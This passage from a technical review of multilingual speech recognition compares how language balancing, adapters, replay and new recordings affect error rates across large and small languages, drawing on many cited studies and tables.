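*Anuvani-LID* reports a similar result for the simpler task of identifying Indian languages. Adding an offset to each language's score during training, based on how common the language is, worked as well as upsampling with β = 1/3. Both methods scored 0.925 on recordings from outside collections. If a rare language does poorly mainly because the model seldom chooses it, developers may be able to fix this without repeating any recordings.

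Google's best model used adapters, which are small extra layers specific to one language. After ordinary training, Kannan and colleagues froze the network, inserted a set of adapters for each language after every encoder layer, and trained only those. Each set added 2.5 million weights to the 120-million-weight model, or about 2%. Compared with using the label alone, the adapters reduced errors by 9% in Kannada, 8% in Urdu and 3% in Tamil, and no language got worse. A developer can also leave the adapters out for languages that don't need them.

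The adapted model beat separate models in all nine languages except Bengali. In Tamil, its WER was 21.6%, compared with 27.6% for a model trained on Tamil alone and 24.5% for a conventional system with its own Tamil dictionary. All these results date from 2019, and the design differs from today's, in which the recogniser often identifies the language itself. Still, they are a reason to check whether a language label would have produced the same gain as balancing. Kuzmenko and colleagues did not test this for Uzbek.

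### Balancing only the spelling

*Advancing LLM-based phoneme-to-grapheme for multilingual speech recognition* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides recognition into two stages. One model converts speech into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and a language model then turns the phonemes into written words. Dong and colleagues kept the phoneme model fixed and rebalanced only the training of the second stage. The gains can't be explained by the system choosing the wrong language less often.

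The experiments used ten languages from Common Voice. Six had between 21 and 150 hours of transcribed speech, and each of these was upsampled by repeating its data until it matched or passed the 272 hours of Italian. Two methods were tried to prepare the second stage for the phoneme model's mistakes. One trains it on the 16 most likely phoneme sequences for each recording, and the other uses eight random samples. The table gives word error rates (WERs) before and after upsampling.

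| Language | Hours | Times each recording appears | Likeliest phonemes | Sampled phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,227 | 1 | 8.04% → 7.95% | 8.24% → 8.22% |
| French | 823 | 1 | 10.31% → 10.13% | 10.53% → 10.62% |
| Russian | 150 | 2 | 3.91% → 3.85% | 4.95% → 3.90% |
| Turkish | 62 | 5 | 7.84% → 6.99% | 9.78% → 7.33% |
| Kyrgyz | 33 | 9 | 5.14% → 3.97% | 7.07% → 2.82% |
| Swedish | 30 | 10 | 14.56% → 12.40% | 15.88% → 10.59% |
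| Tatar | 21 | 14 | 16.41% → 13.25% | 20.65% → 14.34% |

All six smaller languages improved with both methods, and the four large ones hardly changed. The model outputs a language label before the text, so Dong and colleagues could measure how often it identified the language correctly. With sampled phonemes, upsampling slightly lowered that accuracy for Tatar, from 95.8% to 95.2%, but reduced WER by almost a third. The lower WER evidently came from better spelling of Tatar rather than better language identification.

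The upsampling method may explain why recognition did not get worse in English and French. Upsampling raised the six smaller languages from 9% of the data to 32% by adding copies, which made each pass through the data about 35% longer. Dong and colleagues describe the length of training in passes. If they kept the number of passes the same, the model trained on as much English as before, and training took more computing time. In Meta's comparison, the number of steps was fixed, so more training on one language meant less on another.

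Even with upsampling, the single model was less accurate in small languages than an older method that uses a dictionary and a word-sequence model for each language. When Dong and colleagues replaced the second stage with this older method, WER was 6.9% in Tatar, 5.1% in Swedish and 0.9% in Kyrgyz. The older method was less accurate than the single model in all four large languages, with a WER of 14.0% in French.

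### Balancing mixed with other changes

Some of the most impressive figures for balancing come from comparisons between models that differ in several ways. Meng and colleagues credit an intermediate sampling exponent with a 38% improvement in dialect recognition accuracy and a 16.3% relative drop in overall CER for Dolphin-CN-Dialect, with a loss of about 0.2% in standard Mandarin. They compare it with their earlier Dolphin model, but the new model also has different training data and a vocabulary less than half the size, with Chinese text divided into single characters.

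Other changes to the training data also had large effects. When Meng and colleagues added short recordings and shortened some others, the share of missing text in one version's output fell from 9.17% to 3.66%. They discuss natural sampling and equal shares as alternatives but give no error rates for either. Balancing may well have helped the dialects, but we can't tell how much from the published figures. Large differences between dialects remain, with a CER of 2.0% on speech from Tianjin and 20.7% on Min Nan.

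*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), which covers two NVIDIA recognisers for 25 European languages, reports another mixed result. Canary's developers first trained it with both exponents at 0.5, then fine-tuned it for another 10,000 steps on better recordings, with equal shares for the languages other than English. One version switched to the new mix at once, and another moved to it gradually.

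| Average WER | FLEURS (25 languages) | Audiobooks (5 languages) | CoVoST2 (13 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.03% | 7.21% | 8.31% |
| Sudden change | 8.69% | 7.11% | 10.33% |
| Gradual change | 8.40% | 7.27% | 8.85% |

The gradual change reduced errors by 24% on FLEURS but increased them by 6% on CoVoST2. FLEURS recordings were part of the fine-tuning data, and their share rose during the gradual version, so some of the improvement on that test could come from familiarity with similar recordings. The results are better evidence that the way a developer introduces a new mix affects the outcome, since the gradual change raised errors on CoVoST2 much less than the other version did. However, the two versions did not train on exactly the same recordings.

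### When every language has equal hours

Training on equal hours of speech in each language still leaves accuracy very unequal. After two passes through 50 hours per language, Qian and colleagues measured a word error rate of 10.9% in Italian and 70.3% in Belarusian. Using a language model to select the training data reduced errors by 38% in Spanish but by only 6% in Belarusian, where accuracy most needed improvement.

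With one hour of training speech per language, CTC-DRO, the reweighting method of Bartelds and colleagues, greatly reduced the character error rate (CER) for Japanese, but its effects on the other languages in the set were uneven.

| Base model and training | German | English | Hebrew | Japanese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS, ordinary | 5.4% | 11.1% | 30.2% | 90.0% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
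| MMS, reweighted with CTC-DRO | 10.9% | 15.4% | 39.2% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| XLS-R, ordinary | 4.8% | 9.2% | 33.2% | 114.8% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| XLS-R, reweighted with CTC-DRO | 5.7% | 9.6% | 38.6% | 71.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |

With MMS, the average error rate fell from 26.0% to 24.3% even though five of the six languages got worse and German errors doubled. The increases in error were much smaller with XLS-R, so the same method can reduce accuracy by quite different amounts in two models of the same design. Across all the sets with one hour per language, the best-performing language's CER rose from 3.0% to 3.7% on average, but Bartelds and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant.

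They also repeated some runs from different random starting points, which few of the sampling studies did. In a single run with XLS-R on one set of languages, reweighting lowered the worst error rate from 33.2% to 32.2%, but over four runs it raised the average worst error rate from 33.2% to 34.7%. On another set, reweighting did better than ordinary training in all four runs, though the worst error rate under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 15 points.

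Qian and colleagues' experiment is also a reason for caution about results in individual languages. Random selection, which favoured neither language, lowered WER by 3.6 points in Russian and raised it by 2.9 in Turkish compared with two full passes through the data. A change of two or three points in one language on one test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of balancing. The gains in Uzbek and in Dong and colleagues' six smaller languages are more convincing because they recur across tests or training methods.

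### The size of the changes

Studies often report changes in percentage points, which makes losses in large languages look small. In Meta's comparison, equal shares lowered CER by 5.3 points in low-resource languages and raised it by 0.7 points on the European audiobooks. Relative to the original error rates, the two changes are almost the same size. Both measures are valid. The change in points measures how many more words or characters per hundred are transcribed correctly, while the relative change measures what fraction of the original errors was removed.

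The table leaves out Dolphin-CN-Dialect and Canary because their results don't isolate the effect of balancing. Minus signs mean fewer errors.

| Study and comparison | Language or group | Error rate | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keren and colleagues, natural to equal shares | Low-resource | CER 26.40% → 21.14% | −5.3 | −20% |
| | High-resource | CER 6.75% → 6.28% | −0.5 | −7% |
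| | Dravidian | CER 14.08% → 13.16% | −0.9 | −7% |
| | Eight European | CER 3.20% → 3.86% | +0.7 | +21% |
| Keren and colleagues, natural to chosen setting | Low-resource | CER 26.40% → 23.09% | −3.3 | −13% |
| | Eight European | CER 3.20% → 3.32% | +0.1 | +4% |
| Kuzmenko and colleagues, language-balanced fine-tuning | Uzbek (FLEURS) | WER 10.4% → 7.0% | −3.4 | −33% |
| | English (FLEURS) | WER 8.7% → 10.8% | +2.1 | +24% |
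| Kuzmenko and colleagues, rebalanced pretraining | Kyrgyz | WER 9.4% → 8.5% | −0.9 | −10% |
| | English | WER 14.4% → 15.4% | +1.0 | +7% |
| Kannan and colleagues, upsampling without a label | Urdu | WER 70.1% → 48.1% | −22.0 | −31% |
| | Tamil | WER 40.1% → 37.7% | −2.4 | −6% |
| | Hindi | WER 18.5% → 22.3% | +3.8 | +21% |
| Kannan and colleagues, upsampling with a label | Urdu | WER 17.3% → 20.4% | +3.1 | +18% |
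| | Tamil | WER 22.2% → 22.9% | +0.7 | +3% |
| | Hindi | WER 16.0% → 16.2% | +0.2 | +1% |
| Dong and colleagues, upsampling with likeliest phonemes | Tatar | WER 16.41% → 13.25% | −3.2 | −19% |
| | English | WER 8.04% → 7.95% | −0.1 | −1% |
| Bartelds and colleagues, reweighted loss with MMS | Japanese | CER 90.0% → 57.5% | −32.5 | −36% |
| | German | CER 5.4% → 10.9% | +5.5 | +102% |

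## When one language's gain costs another

Balancing raised English errors in several of the comparisons above, in GigaAM's case by about a quarter on one test. Such losses can arise in three ways. If the amount of training is fixed, adding Tamil leaves less of it for English. If the size of the model is fixed, the languages must share its weights. And if developers fine-tune a finished model on a few languages, it can become less accurate on the ones they left out. But training on one language can also improve accuracy in another, sometimes by enough to outweigh these losses.

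### Transfer and interference

Transfer and interference both depend on how each language changes the network's weights. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss in language A, a list of numbers showing how much that loss would change if each weight rose slightly. In the simplest form of training, a small step on language A changes the weights by $-\eta g_A$, where η is the step size. The loss in language B then changes by about

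$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

If the dot product of the gradients for languages A and B is positive, training on A also lowers the loss on B, which is called transfer. If it is negative, training on A raises the loss on B, which is called interference. The sign can change during training, so two languages may help each other at first and interfere later.

Concina, Fong and colleagues (2026) show such a change in *MEUSLI*. They connected Whisper's encoder to a language model through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's features into the language model's input. They trained some projectors from scratch on three to five hours of speech per language, and started others from a projector already trained on 28 European languages. The table gives the WERs.

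| Projector and training | Italian | Spanish | Galician | Czech | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, one language | 129.0% | 121.6% | 158.4% | 156.5% | 162.0% |
| From scratch, all five together | 12.6% | 9.8% | 34.0% | 43.1% | 53.0% |
| Pretrained, one language | 3.4% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 17.3% |
| Pretrained, all five together | 3.7% | 4.7% | 11.1% | 12.9% | 18.6% |

When the projector was trained from scratch, only joint training on all five languages gave usable results. Finnish isn't related to the other four languages, so shared vocabulary can't explain its improvement. The projector probably needed more speech of any kind to learn how to connect the encoder to the language model. The pretrained projector could already do that, and joint training made its recognition slightly worse in all five languages. The pretrained projector's results may overstate its accuracy,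 because its earlier training data overlapped with these recordings.

Transfer can also help languages with much more data. *Massively Multilingual ASR* reports that a joint model for 51 languages, each with 100 to 1,100 hours of speech, lowered WER by an average of 20.9% in relative terms compared with separate models for each language.

But starting from a multilingual projector isn't always better than training a new one. For Ukrainian, with 30 hours of speech, Concina and colleagues got a WER of 16.3% by starting from the multilingual projector and 20.4% by training a new one. For Maltese, they used an encoder that others had already fine-tuned on the language, and the new projector did better, at 18.0% compared with 23.7%.

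### A fixed amount of training

If a training run has a fixed length, every extra Tamil recording displaces one in another language. English can lose accuracy because the model trains on less of it, even if the two languages don't interfere. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* found that adding languages to a text model did not harm its performance in English as long as the amount of English stayed the same.

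Longer training can therefore recover some of the accuracy that large languages lose to balancing, as it did for *Anuvani-LID*, the system that identifies Indian languages but does not transcribe them. Its score for each language, which can be at most 1, combines how many of that language's recordings it finds with how often it is right when it names the language. Balancing at β = 0.5 lowered the score for the eight largest languages by 0.014, and a second training pass recovered 0.008 of that, or 57%. The two smallest languages tested gained far more, rising from 0.742 to 0.930 in the first pass alone. However, the study gives no matching score for two passes with natural sampling, which might also have improved the large languages, so balancing could still lower their scores when both models train for longer.

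More balancing eventually stopped helping. On recordings from outside collections, the average score over languages rose from 0.890 with natural sampling to 0.919 at β = 0.5, then fell to 0.898 with equal shares. Equal shares also widened the gap between speakers in the training data and new speakers, from at most half a point to about 1.5 points out of 100. The wider gap is a sign of overfitting, because training repeated the few speakers of the smallest languages too often.

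### A fixed number of weights

Researchers can test whether languages compete for a model's capacity by comparing a joint model, trained on many languages, with a single-language model of the same size. Radford and colleagues did this for English in 2022, at several sizes of Whisper. Only 65% of the computing in joint training went to transcribing English, so they compared models that had used the same amount of computing on that task. Small joint models did worse than English-only ones, but the largest did better. The largest joint models were slightly ahead even of English-only models that had used as much computing on English as the joint models had used in total.

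Joint training didn't reduce accuracy in English when the model was large enough. The joint models had also learned to translate other languages into English, which gave their decoders extra training in producing English text and may explain some of the benefit. The experiment doesn't show whether a Tamil-only model would have recognized Tamil more accurately.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, trained much larger recognisers, with up to 18 billion weights, on as many as 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. Increasing the size from one billion to nine billion weights cut the average error rate from 59% to 45% in the 50 languages with the least data, each of which had less than 35 hours of speech. Larger models also helped English, whose average WER over six tests fell from 12.1% with 0.25 billion weights to 6.3% with nine billion.

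A larger model can therefore help small languages without reducing accuracy in large ones, although it costs more to train and run. These results don't prove that the languages had been competing for weights, since a larger model may also do better in a single language. Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence of interference when they kept the model at one billion weights and increased the data from 11,250 to 180,000 hours. Accuracy improved in most languages but fell in some. They think similar languages probably interfered with each other, as Chinese may have with Cantonese.

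#### Adding languages

Results differ on how much each additional language hurts performance. In text models, *ATLAS* (2025) estimates only a mild effect. Its formula divides the avoidable part of the loss into one term for limited model size and another for limited data. With ten times as many languages, the first term grows by a factor of $10^{0.11}$, or about 29%, and the second shrinks by about 9% because of transfer between languages.

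*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found a much larger loss in a narrower text task, converting informal spellings to standard ones. Performance peaked with very few languages. With 12, it had fallen by about 40% when each added language brought its own data, and by about 52% when the total amount of data stayed fixed. By contrast, *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) reports that a model for answering spoken questions did better overall after training on 23 languages than on ten. Its developers suggest that this was because the encoder and language model had already learned most of what the task required.

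For transcription, the largest test is in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* by Pratap and colleagues (2024), who built Meta's MMS. They fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on either 61 or 1,107 languages, with and without separate weights for each language. The table gives average error rates on 54 FLEURS languages.

| Model | Trained on 61 languages | Trained on 1,107 languages |
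|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| Adapters and output layer for each language | 19.1% | 18.7% |

Adding more than a thousand languages made the fully shared model worse and the other model slightly better. Pratap and colleagues attribute most of the decline to languages being confused with each other. Too little training may also have contributed. At their usual setting, fine-tuning covered about 40,000 hours of audio, enough for 13 passes through the data for 61 languages but less than one pass for 1,107.

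#### Separate weights and language labels

The adapters, small extra layers like those Google used for Indian languages, add about two million weights per language, or 0.2% of the shared model. For all 1,107 languages that comes to 2.2 billion weights, more than twice the size of the shared model, although the recogniser uses only one language's adapters at a time.

The language-specific adapters help for more than one reason. Each set got another 2,000 training steps on its own language, which the fully shared model did not get. Choosing the right set also requires knowing which language is being spoken, so the system can't confuse one language with another in the way the shared model can.

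*Massively Multilingual ASR* helps separate these effects. Naming the language in the input increased the average WER reduction over single-language models from 20.9% to 23%, and giving groups of languages their own output layers increased it to 28.8%. Separate weights therefore improved accuracy more than the label did in that system, whereas the label accounted for most of the improvement in Kannan and colleagues' recogniser.

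### Forgetting after fine-tuning

If developers fine-tune a recogniser only on new languages, the training loss doesn't penalise changes that make it worse at the old ones. *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026) describes an extreme case in which fine-tuning on Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, raised the English word error rate from 11.1% to 105.5%.

Concina and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they fine-tuned their 28-language recogniser to add Ukrainian. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 1,000 recordings from each original language mixed in, a method known as replay.

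| WER | English | German | Spanish | Polish | Czech | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 11.3% | 107% |
| Fine-tuned on Ukrainian | 9.0% | 15.5% | 90.3% | 100.6% | 108.0% | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuned with replay | 5.2% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 11.0% | 15.2% | 17.6% |

Without replay, the model began to output Ukrainian text for speech in other languages. Polish and Czech, which are related to Ukrainian, were affected most, but similarity can't explain why Spanish did nearly as badly. The average word error rate (WER) across the eight old languages that Concina and colleagues tested rose from 8.0% to 59.0%. Replay brought it back to 9.8% but raised the Ukrainian WER by 1.2 points.

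#### Model size and the amount of new data

In *Unified Gradient Projection*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in three sizes of Whisper. They fine-tuned each model on five new languages (Malay, Indonesian, Filipino, Javanese and Māori), then tested it on those and on four old ones (Thai, Vietnamese, English and French). For replay, they used two hours of speech in each old language. Each cell gives the average error rate in the old languages, then in the new ones.

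| Training | Small | Medium | Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.4% / 46.1% | 10.5% / 46.8% | 6.7% / 26.8% |
| New languages only | 70.8% / 20.8% | 99.8% / 18.6% | 15.6% / 11.4% |
| With replay | 36.1% / 22.6% | 18.8% / 17.1% | 10.8% / 12.9% |
| With replay and projection | 28.4% / 23.3% | 21.1% / 16.5% | 6.7% / 12.9% |

The largest model showed the least forgetting, but the medium model showed more than the small one, so forgetting did not consistently decrease with size. The comparison is also uneven because Ren and colleagues froze the encoder in the two larger models but trained the entire small model.

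The last row adds a method that removes interference from individual training steps. At each step, software calculates a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from equal numbers of recordings in each old language. If the current gradient $g$ conflicts with it, meaning that their product is negative, the software replaces $g$ with

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

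The product of $g'$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero, so by the earlier approximation the step leaves the average loss in the old languages unchanged. One old language can still get worse if another improves. The method nearly eliminated average forgetting in the largest model, but in the medium model the old languages did better with replay alone.

More data in the new languages can make forgetting worse. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on Swahili, Persian and Arabic, the average WER in English, French and Russian ended 35 points above its previous best with five hours of speech per new language, and 112 points above with 50 hours. With replay, the increases were 11 and 28 points.

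#### Changing fewer weights

Developers can also limit how much of the network changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix, the correction is the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d$ matrix, where $r$ is small. With $d$ = 1,280, the width of the largest Whisper models, and $r$ = 8, training adjusts 20,480 numbers instead of 1.6 million.

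In the Kinyarwanda experiment, LoRA limited the English WER to 12.9%. If an application's input is known to be English, developers could also have it switch off the LoRA correction, which would restore the original model exactly.

English accuracy after adaptation also depends on which part of the model is trained. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) reports an English WER of 18.3% after adapting only the decoder to Pacific languages and 31.3% after adapting only the encoder. But adapting the encoder worked better for the Pacific languages.

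#### Which old recordings to replay

Replay works best when the old recordings resemble the speech the model will later have to transcribe. Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, tried to preserve a model's English accuracy while training it on noisy Greek. Adding 577 hours of noisy English meetings kept accuracy on noisy English from collapsing, but adding 835 hours of clean studio English did not.

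Training a model on one kind of speech can also make it less accurate on another kind in the same language. *WaxalNet* (2026), a study of African languages, fine-tuned a small version of Omnilingual ASR on spontaneous speech, separately for each language. Average WER on read speech in six of the languages rose from 36.7% to 42.0%.

Replaying old data can't always eliminate forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay greatly reduced forgetting in text models, but that limited capacity kept it from falling below a certain level. When a model has too few weights for everything it has to remember, old and new data compete for them even with replay.

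### One model or several

A developer can avoid much of this competition by giving languages separate models. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Whisper for each of 102 languages, and the copy beat the original in 77 of them. The median character error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%. They did not fine-tune a shared model on the same recordings, so the new data may explain much of the gain. Zolkepli did make that comparison, and the separate models did better. But a developer would have to store and maintain 102 copies of Whisper, which together contain about 158 billion weights.

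Petrocheilos and colleagues turned to several models after failing to meet all their targets with one. Their 1.7-billion-weight model needed about 1,500 training steps on noisy Greek to lower its WER on that speech to 25.25%. But after only 250 steps, its accuracy at identifying English had fallen to 95%, the minimum they would accept. Changing the mix of recordings extended that limit to 1,250 steps, but Greek WER then stopped improving near 26%. No number of steps met both targets. They ran each experiment only once, so the exact limits are uncertain.

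The company now chooses a model for each recording based on the expected language and type of speech, and sets the language in advance where most callers speak Greek. This removes much of the need for the model to identify English correctly.

#### Fun-ASR-ML and its successor

In 2025, Alibaba instead offered separate models. Its main Fun-ASR model handled Chinese and English, while Fun-ASR-ML also handled Vietnamese, Thai and Indonesian. According to the *Fun-ASR Technical Report*, Alibaba trained Fun-ASR-ML on about 500,000 hours of speech, using less of its Chinese and English data and upsampling the other three languages. People who needed only Chinese or English could keep using the main model, whose training data in those languages had not been reduced to make room for others.

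We can use the report's results to roughly estimate how much accuracy the multilingual model lost. Whisper large-v3 appears in both sets of results, so we can use it to check the scoring. The table gives character error rate (CER) for Chinese and word error rate (WER) for English.

| Test | Fun-ASR | Fun-ASR-ML | Whisper, scored alongside Fun-ASR | Whisper, scored alongside Fun-ASR-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
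| Chinese, FLEURS | 2.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Chinese, WenetSpeech (internet speech) | 5.5% | 6.5% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| English, FLEURS | 5.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| English, LibriSpeech (harder part) | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The two Whisper columns differ by up to two points even though the model is the same, so Alibaba must have prepared or scored the tests differently. Whisper's Chinese error rates are lower in the second set, while Fun-ASR-ML's are higher than Fun-ASR's, which suggests that the multilingual model lost some accuracy in Chinese. There is no clear sign of a loss in English.

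By 2026, Fun-ASR-ML had grown to 31 languages. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model that supports 30 languages and replaces the separate Chinese-English and multilingual models. Hindi is the only Indian language it supports, so the change did not help Tamil speakers.

The new model's design should reduce both competition for weights and confusion between languages. Its decoder is a mixture of experts, which has many blocks of weights but uses only some of them for each token, so it can be much larger without a matching increase in computation. Users can also list the languages they expect, such as Chinese and French, in the instructions.

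On Common Voice, the new model has a lower error rate than the 2025 version of Fun-ASR-ML in Indonesian (3.7%, down from 5.5%) but a higher one in Thai (1.6%, up from 0.9%) and Vietnamese (8.3%, up from 7.4%). Alibaba also changed the decoder and the training data, and it may have scored the tests differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of merging the models.

### Whose errors count

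Even with these remedies, a developer may have to choose between settings that favour different languages. The example below uses first-language speaker counts from India's 2011 census, as listed in *Anuvani-LID*: 528 million for Hindi, 69 million for Tamil and 7.4 million for Santali, a language of eastern India. The error rates are invented.

| | Natural sampling | β = 0.5 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
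| Hindi | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Tamil | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Santali | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Average over languages | 29.3% | **23.3%** | 24.0% |
| Average over speakers | **10.0%** | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| Worst-served language | 60% | 45% | **40%** |

Each measure favours a different setting. The average over languages gives Santali's error rate the same weight as Hindi's, although Hindi has 71 times as many speakers. A 20-point change in Santali's error rate changes the average over speakers less than a half-point change in Hindi's. Judged by the worst-served language, equal shares are best, even though Hindi and Tamil both do better at β = 0.5.

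*Anuvani-LID* calls the degree of balancing a "policy choice" between large and small languages. Its final system uses β = 0.57 but reserves at least 16% of the training examples for English and 11% for Hindi. Without those minimums, English would have had 12.3%. Ren and colleagues' results present a similar choice. In the largest Whisper model, plain fine-tuning gave the lowest error rate in the new languages, while replay with projection gave the lowest in the old ones.

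All three measures treat a one-point change as equally important wherever it occurs. But a Santali transcript with 40% of its words wrong may be as useless as one with 60% wrong, while many Hindi speakers would notice a rise from 8% to 14%. A developer could instead set a maximum error rate for each language, as Petrocheilos and colleagues did for Greek and English. A limit of 10% for Hindi would rule out equal shares in this example, and β = 0.5 would then be best for both Tamil and Santali. If Tamil also had to stay below 12%, none of the three settings would pass, and the developer would need a larger model, separate weights or more Tamil recordings.

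## What new recordings add that repetition cannot

Upsampling gives the network more training on a language by repeating existing recordings. Suppose a developer's 100 hours of Tamil come from 50 people reading sentences in quiet rooms. Ten passes give the network 1,000 hours of training on Tamil, but the recordings still contain only those 50 voices and the words in those sentences, with no street noise.

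### How many repeats help

The best measurements of what a repeat is worth come from language models trained on text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models several times over on a fixed amount of text $U$. They then worked out how much new text, $U_{\text{eq}}$, would have given the same loss in a single pass. If $D$ is the total amount of training, including repeats, the average value of a repeated token is

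$$v = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

The same formula applies to hours of speech. Four passes through 100 hours make 400 hours of training. If the result matched that of a single pass through 250 hours, the 300 repeated hours would have helped as much as 150 new ones, so $v$ would be 0.5.

In the text experiments, a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. The average value of the repeats fell to half after four or five passes in short training runs and after about ten in the longest. Too much repetition did harm, and about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a matching single-pass run ended with a higher loss than that run. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), an older text study, found useful gains for longer, up to about 16 passes.

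Those models repeated all their data, whereas upsampling repeats only the smaller languages. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* by mixing limited German text with unlimited English. The best number of passes through the German rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The researchers think the steady supply of new English kept the models from memorising the German so quickly. Larger models tolerated fewer repeats but still reached a lower loss. In the earlier three-language example, training used each Tamil recording about eight times at β = 0.5 and 42 times with equal shares, so by this standard equal shares would repeat the Tamil too often.

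Repetition may work differently for speech than for text, though there is less evidence on speech. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), which tested recognisers on company earnings calls, found a smaller improvement between three and six passes than between one and three. *BaltiVoice* (2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper on Balti, a language of the western Himalayas. WER fell to 24.8% after about three passes and then stopped improving. Both limits are lower than in the text mixtures, but neither experiment mixed a small language with a large one.

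*Adapt-and-Adjust* (2020) shows how thoroughly a recogniser can memorise upsampled speech. Its character error rate in Kyrgyz was 3.4% on the training recordings and 13.4% on new ones, and in Swedish it was 4.2% and 22.8%. This gap shows that the model had little left to learn from further passes over the same recordings. It doesn't prove that the upsampling was a mistake, because the model still did better in the languages with little data than separate models for each.

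Pretraining without transcripts seems to tolerate far more repetition. In *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024), an encoder went through 912 hours of audio as many as 554 times before the researchers noted diminishing returns. Each pass hides different parts of a recording, so the network has a new problem to solve. But the runs with more repeats also used larger batches, so it's unclear how much the repetition itself helped.

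### More hours or more voices

In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of training speech fixed and varied the number of speakers. The table gives the models' character error rates on accents missing from the training data.

| Training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
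| English, 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

When models were trained on a single American speaker, adding more speech, up to 40 hours, kept lowering the error rate on other American speakers, but the rate on non-native accents stayed near 20%. Five hours from 15 people worked better on those accents than 40 hours from one person. The 40 hours consisted of different sentences, so repeating the same sentences would presumably help even less.

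Recruiting people with different accents made little difference once the number of speakers was fixed. The practical advice for a new language is to record more people, even if each one speaks for less time. *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (2022) supports this advice. With ten hours of transcribed speech, the word error rate was 28% with 24 speakers and 23% with 120. The benefit of adding speakers shrank at around 185.

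### Scripture, parliaments and radio

The cheapest new recordings are those already made and transcribed. Scripture readings exist in a great many languages and come with a text, so developers only have to align the audio with it. Meta's MMS collection of these readings has about 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages, an average of about 40 hours each. It has too few speakers in each language, the weakness Yong and colleagues measured.

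Keren and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained one recogniser on MMS alone, others on all their main sources except the one used for testing, and another on everything. MMS included all the languages in the tests. The table gives character error rates.

| Test | MMS alone | All sources except the test's own | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 35.7% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Common Voice | 43.4% | 33.5% | 19.6% |
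| Audiobooks | 6.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Adding other kinds of recording cut errors by 23% to 41%, even when none came from the same source as the test. The models with more sources also had more hours of recordings available, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Part of the further drop in the last column probably comes from the models learning each collection's microphones and spelling.

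Parliaments and broadcasters offer many more speakers. In *WorldSpeech*, Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) had to match hours of debate to an official record that might be a badly formatted PDF. Their software cuts the audio into short segments, transcribes each with an existing recogniser, and searches the official transcript for the passage most like that output. If the two differ by less than 30% of characters, it keeps the segment with the official wording. Unlike pseudo-labelling, this keeps the recogniser's mistakes out of the training transcripts.

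Asonitis and colleagues collected 65,000 hours of recordings in 76 languages. They fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo separately on each of 23 languages and reported word error rate (WER) for 21 of them. WER fell by an average of 60.8% in relative terms. It fell by 58.3% on the 16 languages they tested with FLEURS, a dataset from outside their sources. *EuroSpeech* (2025), an earlier collection from 22 European parliaments, reduced average WER from 29.2% to 15.1%.

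The 60.8% average reduction in *WorldSpeech* somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Whisper's error rate started above 100% in 14 of the 21 languages, and in Samoan it started at 472%. If those starting rates were capped at 100%, the score of a blank transcript, the average reduction would be 52%. Some baselines also look wrong. Asonitis and colleagues give Whisper a CER of 49.4% on Mandarin FLEURS, while Dang and Ngo measured at most 17.9% for the same model on four Mandarin tests that included FLEURS. A mismatch between traditional and simplified characters could explain the difference. Mandarin isn't included in the 60.8% average, but similar problems might affect languages that are.

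Even so, the results from Asonitis and colleagues are some of the clearest evidence of the effect of new recordings. Each model trained on one language and went through its data once, so neither rebalancing nor repetition can explain the gains. They also varied the hours of training data in eleven languages, and word error rate fell most steeply over the first 200 hours and only slightly after 500.

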